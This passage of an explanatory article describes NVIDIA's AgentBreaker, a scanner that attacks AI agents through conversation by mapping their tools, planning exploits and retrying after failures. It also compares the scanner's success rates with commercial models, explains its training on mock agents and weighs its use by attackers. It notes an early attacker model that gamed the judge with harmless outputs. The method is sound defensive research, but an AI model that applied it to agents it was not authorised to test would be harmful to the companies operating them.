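SC Media calls AgentBreaker open-source, which seems to be true of the method but not of the trained model. The Agent Breaker probe in garak, available by May 2026, shares the scanner's name, and its published code follows almost the same steps. It is probably an early or simplified version of the scanner, although neither garak nor SC Media mentions a connection. By default, the probe attacks with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

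NVIDIA has published the untrained starting model on Hugging Face, but the version that Lanyado and Cohen trained does not appear to be available for download. In a preview of the conference, *AI Agents Take Center Stage at Black Hat USA 2026*, Rousseau (2026) said that an open-source model called WASP-OS would be released, so NVIDIA may have changed its plans or may still release it.

### Why the tools need their own test

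Lanyado and Cohen argue that an ordinary scanner tests only an agent's model. It checks whether the model can be jailbroken or invents facts, and ignores the tools and the harness. If the shop's refund tool accepts any amount, such a scanner won't detect the flaw.

*Agent-Fence* (2026) similarly argues that the most dangerous failures of agents are "unsafe trajectories", meaning harmful sequences of actions, and that most existing tests look only at single responses. It tested the same model in eight agent designs and found that the rate of security failures varied substantially, a difference that testing the model alone would not have shown.

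*Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) takes the opposite view. It objects that simulating a whole agent makes it harder to cover every type of threat. According to Lakera's *The Backbone Breaker Benchmark*, an agent is a chain of separate model calls, and an attack succeeds at one of them, so testers can recreate that moment and test the model there. Lakera, which sells AI security, built its tests from nearly 200,000 attacks by players of its online game. (The game is also called Agent Breaker, but has nothing to do with NVIDIA's scanner.)

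Lakera's method suits a developer choosing between models, because it tests every model in the same situations. But it cannot detect the shop's unlimited refunds, because the test does not include the refund tool.

AgentBreaker attacks only through conversation, so it can test for the most common failure in the July review, agents that take instructions from too many people, but not for an attack hidden in an email that the agent reads later. Other tools cover that case. Lakera's *Red Teaming Agentic Capabilities in NVIDIA NeMo Agent Toolkit* describes tests that place malicious text at a chosen point in an agent's workflow, and the NVIDIA research that Help Net Security reported placed such text in retrieved documents and tool outputs.

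### The attack loop

A scan has five steps:

1. *Map*: the scanner asks the agent what it is for, which tools it has and what each one can do. It asks several times in separate conversations, because an agent may leave something out.
2. *Plan*: an attacking model examines each tool and proposes a weakness.
3. *Attempt*: the attacking model writes a message meant to exploit that weakness, and the scanner sends it.
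4. *Judge*: a model decides from the reply whether the attack worked.
5. *Adapt*: after a failure, the attacking model studies the exchange and writes a better message. After a success, the scanner moves on to the next tool.

In the demonstration, a code-review agent revealed the contents of a secrets file on the third attempt. The garak probe allows five attempts per tool by default.

Lanyado said that major commercial assistants had described all their tools after one polite request. If so, a company gains little by trying to keep its agent's tools secret, and following the kill chain's advice to clean up error messages would hardly slow an attacker who can ask the agent.

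Each attempt starts a new conversation because an agent that has refused once tends to keep refusing. An agent that is asked about its tools and then attacked in the same conversation may also connect the two.

The first agent that Lanyado and Cohen scanned had command-line access, and the attacking model tried to delete the file system. The first attempt was blocked, but a later one succeeded and the agent crashed. They then restricted the attacks to harmless demonstrations. Some commercial models refused to attack, which crashed the scan, so the scanner now skips a tool when a model refuses. A report that shows no vulnerabilities could therefore include tools that were never tested, unless it lists the skipped ones.

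### A judge that rewarded obedience

The judge's early mistake was harder to notice. Sometimes, instead of openly refusing, the attacking model wrote a message that only asked the agent to print "hello world". The agent did so, and the judge recorded a successful exploit because the requested output had appeared. Lanyado and Cohen changed the judge to look for a harmful effect. For example, the shop's assistant has been exploited if it pays the refund, but not if it only repeats the words "refund paid" on request.

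In garak's version, garak gives the judging model the tool's name, the suspected weakness, the attacker's message and the agent's reply. A verdict of "yes" or "partial" counts as a successful attack if the judge is confident enough. The judge never checks the shop's payment records, so it might record a success when the assistant falsely claims to have paid. By default, the same OpenAI model is both attacker and judge, although garak recommends different models for these roles in multi-turn attacks because using one model for both may hide successes.

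*AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025) describes a more reliable check for scanners that attack ordinary software. The tester plants a secret value in the target, in a file or database for example, and ordinary code checks whether the attacker has returned it. The shop could plant a fake customer's order in a test copy of its system and check the test accounts for refunds that should not exist. This takes some preparation for each agent, but a company scanning its own agents has the necessary access.

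### Two success rates

Lanyado and Cohen measured the scanner in two ways:

Exploit success rate = tools with a verified exploit ÷ vulnerable tools

Attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

Suppose a test agent has ten vulnerable tools and the scanner may try each one up to five times. It exploits six of them using 23 messages and uses 20 more on the four it fails to exploit. The exploit success rate is 60%, but the attack success rate is 6 ÷ 43, or 14%.

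The exploit success rate is more useful to a defender, who wants to know how many vulnerabilities the scanner would miss. But calculating it requires knowing which tools are vulnerable, and a company scanning its own agent doesn't know that. The rate therefore describes the scanner's performance only on prepared test agents.

A low attack success rate is weak evidence that an agent is secure, because attackers can save the attacks that work and reuse them. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a public contest in which expert red teamers sent 1.8 million attacks to agents built on 22 models. Just over 60,000 attacks, about 3%, succeeded. The organisers then made a benchmark from the contest data, and it had a success rate of nearly 100% against all the agents they tested.

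### Training on invented agents

Small open models were poor attackers at first, with average exploit success rates of about 40% to 53%, according to SC Media. To improve one, Lanyado and Cohen needed thousands of records of complete attacks, from the first questions to the final success, but no such collection existed. They attacked a few real agents and asked a language model to write variations on the successful attacks, but the variations were too similar to the originals to be useful.

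They then decided to invent the targets. "Our attacker doesn't care if the agent is a real one or not," Cohen said. They wrote 500 profiles of agents for work such as human resources, finance and IT, each with two to ten tools. Every profile came in three response styles and at three levels of security:

500 × 3 × 3 = 4,500 mock agents

One of four open models simulated each agent's replies. Lanyado and Cohen converted the agents into embeddings, kept the 1,000 that differed most from one another, and ran the scanner against them. This produced about 5,000 training examples.

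They trained Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, here about 0.02% of the total. Training took less than an hour on one of NVIDIA's DGX servers.

The first version raised the exploit success rate from 52.4% to 59.6%. Lanyado and Cohen then removed failed attacks, refusals and other poor examples from the training data. They also used several attacking models to get more varied attacks and added a panel of models that comments on a plan before the scanner acts on it.

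| Attacking model | Exploit success rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.2% | 16.1% |
| AgentBreaker, final version | 66.1% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.1% | not reported |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.4% | 14% |
| AgentBreaker, first version | 59.6% | not reported |
| Nemotron before training | 52.4% | not reported |

### How much the results prove

The rates are averages over 30 test agents, which Lanyado and Cohen attacked in 50 scenarios at two security levels. If this gave each model 100 separate results, the margin of error on the difference between two models would be about 13 percentage points, so the 2.1-point gap between AgentBreaker and Claude Opus 4.5 could easily be chance. AgentBreaker might be as good as Claude, or clearly worse. To detect a gap that small four times out of five, each model would have to attack nearly 8,000 vulnerable tools. The margin is probably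 somewhat narrower because every model faced the same agents, but the ranking of the top four models is still uncertain.

The 13.7-point improvement over the untrained model is more convincing, though on the same assumption it only just exceeds the margin. Some of it may also come from the panel and the additional attackers, and reports of the talk do not say whether Claude and the other commercial models were tested with them too. If not, the table compares a small model in an improved scanner with large models in a basic one. Claude Opus 4.5 was also not Anthropic's best model by August, since Claude Fable 5 had come out by June.

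Whether mock agents can replace real ones depends on what the attacker has to learn. Attacking either kind involves persuading a language model, so skill at wording requests should carry over fairly well. Mock agents are probably less useful for learning to exploit real software. In the PandasAI case, the attacker had to escape a restricted version of Python through a permitted library, which a model that only simulates running code doesn't have. A mock agent may also accept an attack that a real tool would reject.

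Lakera's *Inside Agent Breaker* partly supports the use of mock agents. Lakera says the ten simulated applications in its game have the same weaknesses it sees in real products. But it modelled them on real products, whereas Lanyado and Cohen used AI to generate theirs. It is unclear whether the 30 test agents had working tools. If they were mock agents too, the results show mainly that the training carries over to other mock agents. A fair test would run AgentBreaker on working agents whose flaws human testers had already found, such as those in the July review.

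### What a scan costs

An average scan cost about $0.69 with a commercial model and $0.007 with the small one. Lanyado and Cohen applied these prices to a forecast by the research firm Gartner that an average Fortune 500 company will run more than 150,000 agents by 2028:

150,000 × $0.69 = $103,500

150,000 × $0.007 = $1,050

A company that scanned all its agents weekly would pay about $5.4 million a year in the first case and $55,000 in the second. But the average company has fewer than 15 agents in 2025, according to the same forecast, and scanning 15 costs about $10 even with a commercial model, so the price of the model matters little for most companies today. These figures also leave out the cost of staff to read the findings and repair the tools, which would probably be far higher than the cost of either kind of scan.

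For most companies, the better argument for running a model on their own servers is that it doesn't refuse to attack and doesn't send details of their agents to an outside provider. Refusals can hinder defenders. SC Media reports that Hugging Face used an open model to investigate the July attack because the safeguards on Anthropic's models had blocked its work.

### Use by attackers

Criminals would like the same two advantages. A commercial provider can refuse a request or close an account, but nobody supervises a model that a criminal runs on their own machine. Rousseau, whose company Straiker sells AI security, concludes that attackers no longer need access to frontier models. Plaskett (2026), a researcher at the security company NCC Group, says in the conference report *Postcards From Las Vegas* that vulnerability-research companies are already starting to build teams to apply such methods.

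Keeping the trained model private would probably not delay a capable group for long. The starting model is public, the training is short, and the talk explained how to produce the data, which had been the hard part.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that this is a reason to build such tools. Its premise is that safeguards cannot stop people who control open models, and that automated attacks on thousands of targets are profitable even at a low success rate, so defenders should develop the same abilities first. The premise is sound, and at a 14% success rate an attacker needs only about seven messages per success. But it doesn't follow that publishing any particular tool helps defenders more than attackers, because companies, unlike criminals, also have to repair what the scanner finds.

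Defenders can scan an agent before release, and an attacker's failed messages leave traces in the logs. The attacker also has to be able to talk to the agent, so the July review's first recommendation, to answer only named users, would shut most outsiders out of a company's internal agents. The shop's assistant has to answer strangers, so its protection has to come from limits on its tools, such as a maximum refund.
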